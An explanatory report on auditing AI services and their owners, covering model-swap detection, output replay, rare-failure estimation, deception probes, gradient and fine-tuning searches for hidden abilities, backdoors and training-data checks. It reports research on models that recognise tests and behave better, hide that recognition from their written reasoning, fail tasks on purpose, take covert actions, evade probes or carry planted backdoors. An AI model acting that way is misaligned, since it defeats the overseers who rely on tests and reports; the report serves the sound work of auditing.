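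This low-cost test gives false alarms. When the team told DeepSeek Flash to answer in lower case, or made similar changes to its instructions, the unchanged model passed at most 1% of the audits. An auditor therefore can't tell from a failed test whether the owner changed the model or only the system prompt. The auditor may want to know about either, since both can change what customers get, but should not accuse the owner of swapping the model on this evidence alone. Miao and colleagues also leave open how to catch an owner who recognises the test, which is easy to do because it asks for a random colour 50 times.

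Testing the wrong model can seriously distort an audit. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 interfaces from three unofficial resellers. For 11 of them, the answers looked more like another model's than the advertised model's. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the official interface, but only about 37% through the resellers. On one test of harmful requests, it scored 0.90 for harmfulness through the official interface and less than 0.70 through the resellers, so an auditor who had used a reseller would have underestimated the danger of the real model.

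Because nobody outside knew which models the resellers were running, the team also built six interfaces, three serving the advertised model and three serving a substitute. On these, Gao and colleagues' test missed 18.67% of the swaps and wrongly flagged 4.67% of the cases without one. Comparing benchmark scores can also fail to reveal a swap. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that one reseller appeared to be selling as GPT-4o-mini, scored within two points of GPT-4o-mini on a set of hard science questions, though it scored 11 points lower in competition mathematics.

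Passing any of these tests shows only that the interfaces behave alike on the prompts tested. If a filter acts only on requests about cyberattacks, an auditor who compares only continuations of Wikipedia articles will miss it. To check the developer's claim, the auditor should also compare the interfaces on such requests, even though the owner is more likely to recognise these requests.

### Replaying the service's answers on the supplied weights

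An auditor who receives the weights should first get a commitment to them in the form of a cryptographic hash of the file, which would change if even one weight changed. The owner should send the hash before learning what the tests will be. The commitment should also cover the system prompt, filters, compression level and randomness settings, because the weights alone do not determine what the service does.

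As in the hidden audit, the owner can still commit to the wrong model. To check whether the service uses the committed weights, the auditor can run real customer requests on those weights and compare the results with the answers the customers received.

This check is fairly simple in the lender's case. The auditor can collect decision letters and submitted details from applicants, run those details through the supplied model, and compare the decisions. Small rounding differences could change the decision only for applicants very close to the cut-off. Any other mismatch needs an explanation, such as a loan officer having overruled the model.

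The auditor should not rely entirely on the owner's logs, because the owner could run the substitute model on old requests and present the results as what customers received. The auditor can guard against this by including answers that it collected through ordinary accounts or that customers kept.

Replaying a language model's answers also requires the random numbers that the service used. A computer generates these from a starting number, called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Many services choose each word by adding a random number to every logit and picking the word with the highest total. Suppose "yes" has a logit of 3.00 and "no" has 2.90, and the seed gives random numbers of 0.10 and 0.25. The totals are 3.10 and 3.15, so the model should write "no". The owner and auditor have to agree in advance how to set the seeds. Otherwise, the owner could search afterwards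 for seeds that make the audited model reproduce answers that came from a different one.

Karvonen and colleagues turn this into a test. For each word or piece of a word in the service's answer, the auditor calculates how far its total falls below the highest total:

(ℓ[v] + T × g[v]) − (ℓ[c] + T × g[c]).

Here v is the word the auditor's copy would have chosen, c is the word the service gave, ℓ is the logit, g is the random number, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. If the two words are the same, the result is zero. If the service wrote "yes" in the example above, the result is 0.05 at a temperature of 1. The auditor averages these results over many words and flags the service if the average is too high.

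More than 98% of the words matched when the service ran as claimed. Within 300 words or word pieces, the test distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits per weight from the original almost perfectly (AUROC above 0.999, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect). Checking an answer takes less computation than writing it, because the auditor's copy of the model can process all the words at once. If the owner won't share its random seeds, the auditor can send its own queries with the randomness turned off and replay those.

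The owner could instead record a summary of the model's activations with each answer. This method needs no shared seed, and Karvonen and colleagues' version detected 4-bit compression from two words or word pieces. But it shows only that the activations match the text, not that the model wrote the text. An owner could write any text, run it through the committed model and record the activations.

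### How much difference to allow

Even if the service is running the audited model, a replay does not match perfectly, because computers round numbers as they calculate. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each addition rounds back down to 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. The order of the additions in a language model depends on the hardware, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. A tiny rounding difference can change one word, and every later word may then change too. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt, with the randomness turned off, produced 80 different answers. Their test keeps a changed word from affecting later ones by giving the auditor's copy of the model the service's own text up to each word.

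The auditor still has to allow some difference in results, and an owner can hide small changes within that allowance. To set the allowance, the auditor runs the genuine model on each type of hardware the owner might use and records how much the results vary. The auditor should do these runs itself, since an owner could exaggerate the normal variation. Allowing for more types of hardware gives the owner more room to cheat. When Karvonen and colleagues allowed for two types of graphics processor, their test had trouble detecting a rise in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 in one Qwen model.

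Averages can also hide rare substitutions. If the owner sends one request in 1,000 to a different model and the auditor replays 300 requests chosen at random, there is about a 74% chance that none of those 300 went to the other model. An auditor checking the developer's claim should therefore replay mainly requests about cyberattacks.

Using identical hardware and software, with programs that always add numbers in the same order, can remove the variation. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes converting the model's calculations to whole numbers so that repeated runs give identical results. The auditor could then compare hashes of the outputs without allowing for variation. But the converted model only approximates the original, so the owner would have to use the converted version in its service and the auditor would have to test it. Certified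 hardware or zero-knowledge proofs could also show that answers came from a committed model.

### What to repeat after an update

A match on the day of the audit does not show what the service will run a month later. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* mentions a study of political polarisation on Facebook in 2020, during which the platform's algorithm changed without notice. The owner should have to report every change and make a new commitment. How much the auditor must repeat depends on what changed.

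| Change | What the auditor has to repeat |
|---|---|
| Weights, including fine-tuning and compression | All tests of the model, and the replay |
| System prompt or filters | Tests by queries, the comparison with the public service, and the replay; tests run on the weights alone still hold |
| Temperature or other settings for randomness | Tests by queries, and the replay with the new settings |
| Hardware or serving software | The runs that set the allowance, and the replay |

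To catch changes that the owner doesn't report, the auditor can compare the public service's current answers with its earlier ones. Gao and colleagues' test can do this without access to the weights if the auditor saved enough answers at the time of the audit. At Miao and colleagues' prices, running their test every day for a year would cost about $1 to $18. The auditor should vary the accounts, times and prompts so that the owner cannot prepare for the checks. If a check fails, the auditor can ask what changed and repeat the replay before relying on the old findings.

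## Testing with probabilities, activations, gradients and weights

An auditor with more than black-box access can measure things that would take millions of queries to reveal, or that queries would never reveal. The auditor should take these measurements itself, by running the committed weights on a machine it controls. The owner then cannot alter the numbers, though it may have trained the model with the audit in mind.

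### Measuring rare answers with output probabilities

An auditor who sees 1,000 answers without a failure cannot tell whether the true failure rate is one in a hundred thousand or one in ten billion. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) studies how to measure such small rates.

Models that refuse a dangerous request once often comply if someone repeats it enough times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests, without using tricks to get around refusals. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the team drew 10,000 random answers to each request, more than three million for this one model, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

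Log-probabilities can replace much of this sampling. The probability that a model writes a particular answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. If the first word of a dangerous answer has a probability of 0.001 and the next three have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00065. An auditor would have to sample about 1,500 answers, on average, to see it once, but could calculate its probability from log-probabilities in one pass through the model. The probability of one wording is only a lower bound on the failure rate, because the model could give the same dangerous help in other words.

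Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such figures to forecast failures that a small test would miss. For each test request, they calculate the probability of a dangerous answer. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of requests. If Q(n) is the probability that only one request in n exceeds, they assume that for large n

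−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

and estimate the constants C and k from the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose Q(100) is 10⁻⁶ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and it should shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase, to about 2.7 at 10,000 requests and 1.8 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 requests would then draw a dangerous answer about one time in 60.

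Most of the team worked at Anthropic, and they tested the method on its Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all settings, the method underestimated the risk from the worst request 34% of the time. The forecasts assume that later requests resemble the test requests. That assumption fails if an attacker keeps improving the wording.

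Angell and colleagues estimate the failure rate for one request at a time. They build an unsafe version of the model, sample answers from that, and correct for how much more often it gives each answer. The estimate from k answers is

(1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x),

where h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is its probability under the real model, and q(x) is its probability under the unsafe version. Suppose the model has only one harmful answer, with a probability of 0.0001, and the unsafe version gives it 20% of the time. About 100 of 500 samples will be harmful, and each counts for 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. They add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the true rate of 0.0001. An auditor who sampled the real model 500 times would most likely have seen nothing.

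The method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The team made the unsafe versions by steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations, so the published method needs access to more than output probabilities. The team mentions prompting as an alternative, which an auditor with only log-probabilities could try. They also found that an innocuous rewording can change a request's failure rate by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate figure for one wording may not hold for another.

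Activations can also direct the sampling. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many answers at once, pause them at intervals, and use the activations to group answers that look about equally likely to turn harmful. They copy answers in the sparse groups, drop some from the crowded ones, and adjust how much each answer counts. A poor grouping makes the estimate noisier, but it stays correct on average. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared methods on very small language models, for outputs as rare as one in a billion. Methods that searched over prompts often found nothing and returned zero, while one that recombined activations tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that a method that overestimates may be better for auditing catastrophic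 risks.

An owner who computes the probabilities can report probabilities lower than the true ones. The auditor can catch large falsifications by sampling, because an answer with a reported probability of 5% should appear about 50 times in 1,000 samples. This check does not work for one-in-a-million answers, so the auditor must compute those probabilities from the committed weights.

### Written reasoning is also an explanation

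Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, often called the chain of thought, can be very useful to an auditor. If a model writes that it should fail a test on purpose and then fails it, the auditor has strong evidence that the failure does not show a lack of ability.

But the text is the model's own account of what it is doing, and it can be incomplete or wrong. The words influence the answer because the model reads them as it continues to write. However, each word comes from a calculation over a great many activations, and the words need not describe that calculation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made this kind of mistake when it rated gender as irrelevant to an answer that depended on gender.

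The owner can also show the auditor a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original text, or train the model on reasoning that leaves out whatever an auditor would look for. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of training in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They taught the open model Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test. They then had another model remove any mention of tests or the symbol from examples of reasoning, and trained Qwen on the edited examples.

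On TruthfulQA, a standard set of questions, the original model's reasoning mentioned 43% of the time that it seemed to be answering a test question. For the retrained model this fell to 20%, but it put the symbol in 99.9% of its answers when a prompt identified it as one of the models with this habit. Training made the reasoning less informative but did not stop the model from recognising tests.

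Developers can cause this without meaning to. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) points to numerous incidents in which training accidentally put pressure on leading models' written reasoning. A change in what models write can therefore be hard to interpret. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests of Claude Opus 4.6 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). When AISI asked afterwards, the model identified 45.5% of tests as tests, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Yet it mentioned being tested unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

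### Apollo Research's case for internal access

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception before their release, argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that auditors now need internal access because models can recognise tests. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. Neither its answers nor its reasoning would then show the auditor how it behaves in ordinary use. Apollo adds that safety training can suppress the outward signs of a bad goal without removing the goal, and that activations are harder to disguise than text.

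Apollo's most direct evidence comes from a joint project with OpenAI, in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Apollo relies on Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview for evidence of recognition that the model does not put into words. Anthropic's tools found signs of this unspoken recognition at a rate of 6.5%, while the model mentioned being tested at a rate of 0.8%. Anthropic also suppressed activations in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 that are associated with recognising a test, and some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

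Apollo wants outside evaluators to have at least the model's raw written reasoning, its activations, the ability to fine-tune it, and versions with fewer safeguards. If the owner can suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested when running its own evaluations, Apollo thinks outside evaluators should be able to do the same.

The o3 result supports only part of this, because the researchers needed to edit the model's reasoning but not to see its activations. The effect also varies in size. In experiments on open reasoning models cited by Donnelly and colleagues, adding or removing remarks about tests changed the answers little. Apollo, as an evaluator, would also benefit from the access it recommends. Still, an auditor who can only query a model cannot find out whether it behaves like o3 or like those open models, which is a good reason to let auditors repeat the experiment.

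### Reading activations with probes

A probe is a small classifier that detects a property, such as lying, from a model's activations. To build one, the auditor runs the model on labeled examples, such as known lies and known honest answers, and records the activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. The auditor chooses weights that separate the two groups of examples as well as possible, then applies the probe to new cases.

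Suppose the developer's model fails a hacking exercise, and the auditor asks the model whether it did its best. If the model says yes, a probe could show whether its activations during that answer look more like those during its honest answers or its lies. The auditor would first need to know that the probe works on this kind of lie.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested this at AISI. They produced 13 models that hid something and denied it when asked. Some, for example, deliberately did badly on maths questions in English. To make sure that the denials were lies, the team kept only training examples in which the written reasoning showed that the model knew what it was hiding.

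The results were much worse for these models than for models prompted to lie. The scores below are medians of balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.50.

| Detector | Models prompted to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probe in the style of Apollo's | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Activation probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
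| Output probabilities of answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

An AI judge that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the models trained to lie, but Cooney and colleagues at AISI had selected for reasoning that revealed the lie. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a probe that caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms. That figure fell to 73.2% after Cooney's team fixed an error in how the published code set the threshold.

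Hollinsworth and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, did far better in the same setting with more data and larger probes. They trained on 163,016 conversations, and their most powerful probe read activations from several layers and many words at once. In one test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, and only one of them was lying. The probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials, although nothing in the text distinguished the two. Such a probe could help an auditor check a denial, but the auditor would still have to know which goal or ability to ask about.

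A probe can have an excellent AUROC and still miss most lies. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified claims had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 18.9% of the deceptive transcripts at a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of ordinary turns. If an auditor's probe had those rates per transcript, and 100 of 10,000 transcripts were deceptive, it would flag 19 deceptive transcripts and 99 honest ones. The activations also came from GLM-4.7-Flash processing transcripts that Gemini had produced, so the probe could detect signs of deception in the text but not what Gemini had computed.

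Probes have so far been less successful at detecting unspoken recognition of a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found in six open models that what a model represents internally about being tested can differ from what it writes. To see whether this internal representation could be detected, Donnelly and colleagues tested ten linear probes, one of them from Anthropic, and two other kinds of tool, using the § symbol as the correct answer. None detected recognition reliably. The tools may have been at a disadvantage because the team built them on the original model and applied them to the retrained one. But the retrained model relied on obvious cues, which should have made its recognition easier to detect.

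This weakens one part of Apollo's argument. Anthropic's 6.5% figure for unspoken recognition depends on tools that nobody can yet check case by case. So far, internal access helps auditors more when they change a model and watch its behaviour than when they try to read what it has recognised.

An owner who knows the auditor's probe could train the model until the probe no longer reacts. Cooney and colleagues did not test their detectors against this. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) cites two earlier papers for the view that probes are trivially easy to evade. It also reports that probes trained on plain, uniform examples learn shortcuts and fail after trivial changes, though adding examples in four other styles was enough to make them work on new styles. An auditor should therefore train its probes on varied text and keep them secret until the owner has committed to the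 weights.

### Explaining a decision without the owner's help

Activations and gradients also let the auditor explain the lender's decisions independently. If the lender's model takes the applicant's sex as an input, the gradient shows how strongly the score responds to it. If the model doesn't take sex as an input, it may still infer it from other details. The auditor can check for this by training a probe to predict sex from the activations.

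A successful probe shows that the model has the information but not that the model uses it. The auditor can test for use by removing the part of the activations that the probe reads and rerunning the same applications. If the women's approval rate rises from 48% to 56% and the men's stays at 60%, the model was using that part of the activations to the women's disadvantage. If nothing changes, the model may carry the same information in another form.

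Auditors who run LIME or SHAP themselves can still be fooled by models like those of Slack and colleagues, which detect the tools' altered copies of applications. Gradients calculated on real applications avoid this trick, but they measure only the effects of very small changes. If a model rounds income to the nearest thousand dollars before using it, the gradient for income is zero almost everywhere, even if income decides the loan. An auditor who looked only at gradients would conclude that income didn't matter. The auditor should treat any explanation as a prediction about which decisions would change, and test that prediction on real applications.

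### Searching for failures with gradients

An auditor cannot try every prompt the developer's claim covers, because there are more possible strings of 20 word pieces than particles in the known universe (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*). Gradients make the search more efficient. The auditor adds filler text to a dangerous request and uses them to calculate how changing each piece of the filler would affect the probability of a dangerous answer. The auditor then tries a batch of the most promising replacements, keeps the best one and repeats the process.

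If the search finds a prompt that produces a working attack plan, the developer's claim is false. The auditor can try the same prompt on the public service to see whether the filters stop it. If the search finds nothing, the auditor learns only that this method failed with the computing time available. The search can miss abilities the model has, and Che and colleagues measured how much it misses.

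They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which correctly answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. They used eight published methods to remove this knowledge, then tried to recover it with 11 attacks. Five attacks worked through prompts, and two of those used gradients. The other six changed the model by altering its activations, deleting some of its weights or fine-tuning it. They designed each attack to work on any question, so that a higher score would reflect recovered knowledge rather than an attack that forced a particular answer.

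The removal method with the best overall score cut correct answers to 26%, about the same as guessing, and did little damage to the model's other abilities. The best prompt attack raised that figure only to 28%, but the best attack that changed the model raised it to 66%. Across all eight methods, prompt attacks recovered at most 14 percentage points. An auditor who relied on prompts, even ones found with gradients, would have concluded that most of these models had lost the knowledge.

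### Fine-tuning as a test for suppressed ability

Fine-tuning was especially effective at restoring the knowledge. Che and colleagues used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. For six of the eight removal methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. One method, designed to resist tampering, withstood almost all the fine-tuning, but the resulting model could barely write fluently.

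The auditor has to check that fine-tuning revealed an ability rather than taught it. A model is unlikely to learn a whole subject from so few examples. To test this, the auditor can fine-tune a similar model, known to lack the ability, on the same examples. If that model improves just as much, the examples taught the skill. The auditor can also fine-tune the original model on unrelated text, as Che and colleagues did with Wikipedia articles, since any hacking skill that appears afterwards cannot have come from the text.

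The fine-tuning test is useful even though customers usually cannot change a model's weights, because the result can also indicate what prompts might achieve. On 64 of 65 versions of the model, fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks. AISI then tried a prompt attack of its own that it had kept secret from the rest of the team, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning therefore gives the auditor a cautious estimate of what an attacker might achieve with a prompt that nobody has thought of yet.

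These results come from testing one fairly small model and its variants on knowledge questions. An ability that involves many steps, such as attacking a computer network, may be harder to restore with 128 examples. *TamperBench* (2026) collects many ways of fine-tuning and otherwise tampering with a model into a standard test suite, so auditors no longer have to assemble the methods themselves.

If the owner runs the fine-tuning for the auditor, it can cheat by training too little or not at all. The auditor can add examples that teach a harmless new skill, such as using a made-up code, and check that the model learns it. The owner could still train on the code and leave out the hacking examples, so the auditor should control the machine that does the training.

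### Planted behaviour that even full weights may not reveal

An owner can plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the model's output when the input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside firm to train its loan model. The firm could secretly tell paying applicants how to guarantee approval with a tiny change to their applications, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

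They proved that an auditor may be unable to detect such a backdoor, assuming that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. Cryptography relies on similar assumptions. Under these assumptions, the owner of any classifier can plant a backdoor such that an auditor who can only query the model cannot find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ.

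If the auditor has the full weights, the proof applies to two simple kinds of model that start from randomly chosen features of the input. One uses a method called random Fourier features, and the other is a type of neural network with a single hidden layer. The auditor cannot tell whether such a model has a backdoor, even with the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether this is also true of other popular training methods, and did not prove it for the deep networks behind language models.

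A backdoor of this kind must almost never be triggered by chance, or ordinary tests would expose it. It therefore has almost no effect on the lender's approval rates for men and women, and the auditor's measurement of the gap between them still holds. But the auditor could not certify that no applicant can buy an approval, or certify the developer's claim, which is also that something never happens.

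*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) identifies a case in which the auditor has a better chance, where an attacker plants a backdoor only by adding training examples labelled according to the secret rule. Because the model learned the rule from labelled examples, an auditor with the weights and as many such examples as the attacker used can learn it too. An attacker can't plant a rule this way if it is too hard to learn from examples. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the theory.

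Kaneko's result is more useful against outsiders who tamper with an owner's data than against a dishonest owner, who can also choose the random numbers used in training or write a secret directly into the weights. The result covers neither of these methods. The auditor also needs examples of the trigger, which access to the weights does not provide.

An auditor who cannot find a backdoor may be able to prevent the owner from planting one. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest having the owner prove that it carried out the training correctly, using random numbers it did not choose. They also suggest adding random noise to the model's inputs, but this works only if the auditor knows roughly how much the trigger changes an input. Further training may not remove the backdoor, because the version that queries cannot detect can be built to survive it.

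### What would support the developer's claim

The auditor could test the claim that the model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack by building a simulated company network and telling the model to break in. Some results would support the claim much more strongly than others.

| Result | Support for "the model lacks this ability" |
|---|---|
| The model refuses to try | Almost none, because safety training can produce refusals without removing the ability |
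| The model tries and fails | Weak, because it may have recognised the test or failed on purpose |
| Its reasoning and a probe show no sign of deliberate failure | Slightly stronger, if the probe has worked on models trained to fail on purpose |
| A gradient-guided search finds no prompt that works | Moderate, but prompts can miss abilities that fine-tuning would restore |
| The model still fails after fine-tuning on hacking examples | Strongest, if the same procedure has restored hidden abilities in other models |
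| Any version of the model succeeds | None; the claim is false unless the fine-tuning taught the skill |

Failure after fine-tuning is good evidence only if fine-tuning would probably have revealed the ability. The auditor can estimate this chance, r, by suppressing hacking skills in other models and counting how often the procedure restores them. If h is the probability, before the test, that the developer's model has a hidden ability, the probability after a failed test is

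h(1 − r) / (h(1 − r) + 1 − h).

If the auditor starts with a 50% probability that the model has a hidden ability, and the procedure restores 90% of hidden abilities, a test that restores nothing lowers that probability to about 9%. If the procedure restores only half of them, the probability is still 33%. The calculation also assumes that the owner did not use a more effective hiding method than those the auditor practised on.

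The auditor's conclusion also depends on the number of attempts. If the fine-tuned model fails all 50 attempts at an exercise, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that its success rate on that exercise is below about 6%. An attacker with better tools or more time might still do better. The auditor could therefore report that the model failed a particular exercise with particular tools and a stated amount of fine-tuning, but not that it could never carry out an attack.

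If the fine-tuned model succeeds, the developer may fall back on the narrower claim that customers cannot bring out the ability. Whether they can depends on the filters and the prompts customers can send, so the auditor would have to test this claim on the public service.

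## Checking training data, code, records and staff accounts

Tests on a model, even with full access to its weights, show what it does now but not how the owner built it or what the owner knew. A lender may say that it never trained its model on applicants' ethnicity, or a developer may say that it removed a hospital's records when the hospital asked. To check such claims, the auditor needs access to the training data, code, internal documents and staff. The auditor also needs these to find out which internal tests failed and who decided to release the model anyway.

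Training data also affects how the auditor should interpret test results. Casper and colleagues note that access to the data helps avoid problems from contamination, where test questions end up in the training data. A model trained on a public list of harmful requests may refuse everything on the list and still help with similar requests.

But the owner supplies these materials, just as it supplies a ranking of features. The auditor therefore needs to compare them with something the owner would find hard to alter, such as the model's behaviour, a commitment the owner made earlier, or a record someone else holds.

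### The data Facebook gave to researchers

In 2018, the academics Gary King and Nathaniel Persily founded Social Science One to give outside researchers access to Facebook's data. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* cites the project as an example of access that companies promised and then repeatedly delayed. In 2021, Craig Timberg reported in The Washington Post that the data Facebook eventually provided covered only about half of its US users, those who engaged with political pages enough to make their leanings clear. Facebook had said the data covered all its US users, and researchers had already published work that relied on it. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error.

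Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, found the problem when the data did not match a report that Facebook had published about its most widely viewed content. He needed a second source because a dataset may contain no sign of the people missing from it. But the report also came from Facebook, and a company that wanted to deceive researchers could have made the two agree.

### Auditing the dataset itself

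Auditors can examine a public dataset without the owner's help. LAION, a German non-profit organisation, publishes large collections of links to images with their captions, which developers have used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. *Multimodal Datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) reports that a LAION collection of 400 million images contained pornography, racist slurs and depictions of rape, and that even innocuous search words connected with women brought up pornographic images. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane et al., 2023) reports that the rate of hateful text was nearly 12% higher in a collection of two billion images than in this one.

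In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched an even larger LAION collection for images of child sexual abuse. He compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known illegal ones, so he did not have to look at them. He used other software to find similar material. He identified more than 3,200 suspected images, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000. LAION withdrew the collection and later released a cleaned version.

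An auditor can run similar searches on a private dataset, but only on the part that the owner hands over. Suppose a lender approved 60% of 10,000 male applicants and 45% of 10,000 female applicants. If the auditor asks for a sample of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the lender can pick 600 approved and 400 refused applicants from each group, which hides the gap even though every record is genuine. The auditor should therefore draw its own sample from a complete list, and check the length of the list against a figure from elsewhere, such as the number of applications the lender reported to its regulator.

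Even a complete and clean dataset tells the auditor nothing about the model if the owner trained the model on something else.

### Why the weights do not reveal the training data

An auditor cannot work out the training data from a model's weights, because different data can produce the same weights. At each training step, the computer takes a small batch of examples, calculates how each one would change the weights, and applies the average change. Suppose a model has only one weight. If a batch contains two loan applications that would raise the weight by 1 and 3, the weight rises by 2. A batch of two other applications that would each raise it by 2 has the same effect, so the auditor cannot tell from the model which batch the lender used.

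European law allows people to ask a company to delete their data. The most reliable way to remove someone's data from a model is to train it again without that data, which is expensive. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that an owner could instead keep the old model and rewrite the training record. For every batch that contained the person's data, the owner looks for a substitute batch that changes the weights by nearly the same amount. The forged record then describes a training run that never used the person's data but ends with the weights the owner already has.

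Thudi and colleagues conclude that nobody can use a model's weights to prove that data was removed. An owner can at most show that it followed a removal procedure, and outsiders have to be able to check that it did.

### Testing whether a model memorised a text

A language model usually predicts text from its training data a little better than similar text it has never seen. An auditor who can see the model's output probabilities can therefore look for signs that it was trained on a particular document. The auditor compares how well the model predicts that document with how well it predicts others known to be absent from the training data. Researchers call this membership inference.

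The early results were poor. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested models with up to 12 billion weights and found that the methods barely beat guessing in most settings. Developers train these models on huge datasets and repeat the data only a few times, so each document leaves little trace. Some methods had appeared to work because they detected that documents in the training data were older than those outside it. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried one of the strongest methods, which requires training many other models for comparison. Its AUROC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

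*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) describes a newer method. It divides a long document into passages, combines several measures of how well the model predicts each one, and gives extra weight to the passages with the strongest signs of memorisation. The table shows how many training documents the method correctly identified when it wrongly flagged 1% of the documents not used in training.

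| Documents | Stage of training | Caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | Initial training | 15.6% | 0.755 |
| Synthetic web text | Fine-tuning, ten passes through the data | 15.2% | 0.848 |
| Medical questions and answers | Fine-tuning, two passes through the data | 53.5% | 0.970 |

Suppose a publisher tests 1,000 papers and the developer used 100 of them. At the rates for scientific papers, the method would flag about 16 papers that the developer used and 9 that it did not, so more than a third of the accusations would be false.

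The method works much better on whole collections than on individual papers. When the developer had used half the papers in a collection, the test flagged the collection about 75% of the time with 30 papers and nearly always with 100. But when Niu and colleagues tried to name the individual papers while keeping false accusations to 10% of their list, they found fewer than a tenth of those the developer had used. A publisher can therefore have good evidence that a developer trained on its journal without being able to say which articles the developer used.

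These error rates depend on the comparison documents, which have to resemble the suspect ones in everything except their use in training. When the team changed the comparison set for the medical records to include more long answers, false accusations in one setting rose above the 10% limit. The method also needs some documents that the auditor already knows were or were not used in training. The team suggests that the developer could help identify them, but a dishonest developer could mislabel them. For the documents not used in training, the auditor could instead choose texts that appeared after the model's release, but the difference in dates could then mislead the test, as it did in the earlier studies.

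An owner can also challenge the test in court. Rezaei and Liu found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) that such tests often flag records that merely resemble one in the training data. The owner could demonstrate this on a few similar records to cast doubt on the auditor's whole case.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, make a more general objection. To know how often a test would wrongly indicate that a model trained on a text, the auditor would have to see how the same model would behave if it had not trained on that text. Nobody outside the company can retrain a large commercial model to do this. Comparing a published article with the author's unpublished drafts does not solve the problem either, because the model may have trained on other texts that quote or discuss the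 published version.

They recommend evidence that does not need such a comparison. A news publisher could add a random nine-digit number to each article before putting it online. The auditor later ranks the number among all the possible ones according to how well the model predicts them. If a number counts as memorised when it comes in the top k out of N possible numbers, the chance of a false accusation is at most

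k/N.

However the model ranks the numbers, only k of them can be in the top k, and the publisher picked its number at random without knowing the ranking. With a billion possible numbers and a cut-off of 1,000, the chance that the publisher's number makes the cut by luck is one in a million. The publisher should commit to its numbers in advance, so that the developer cannot accuse it of choosing a convenient one afterwards.

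Zhang, Das and colleagues also accept, as evidence of training, watermarks that a publisher adds to its data and long passages that the model reproduces word for word. Random numbers and watermarks work only if someone added them to the data before training, but an auditor can look for copied passages from any text.

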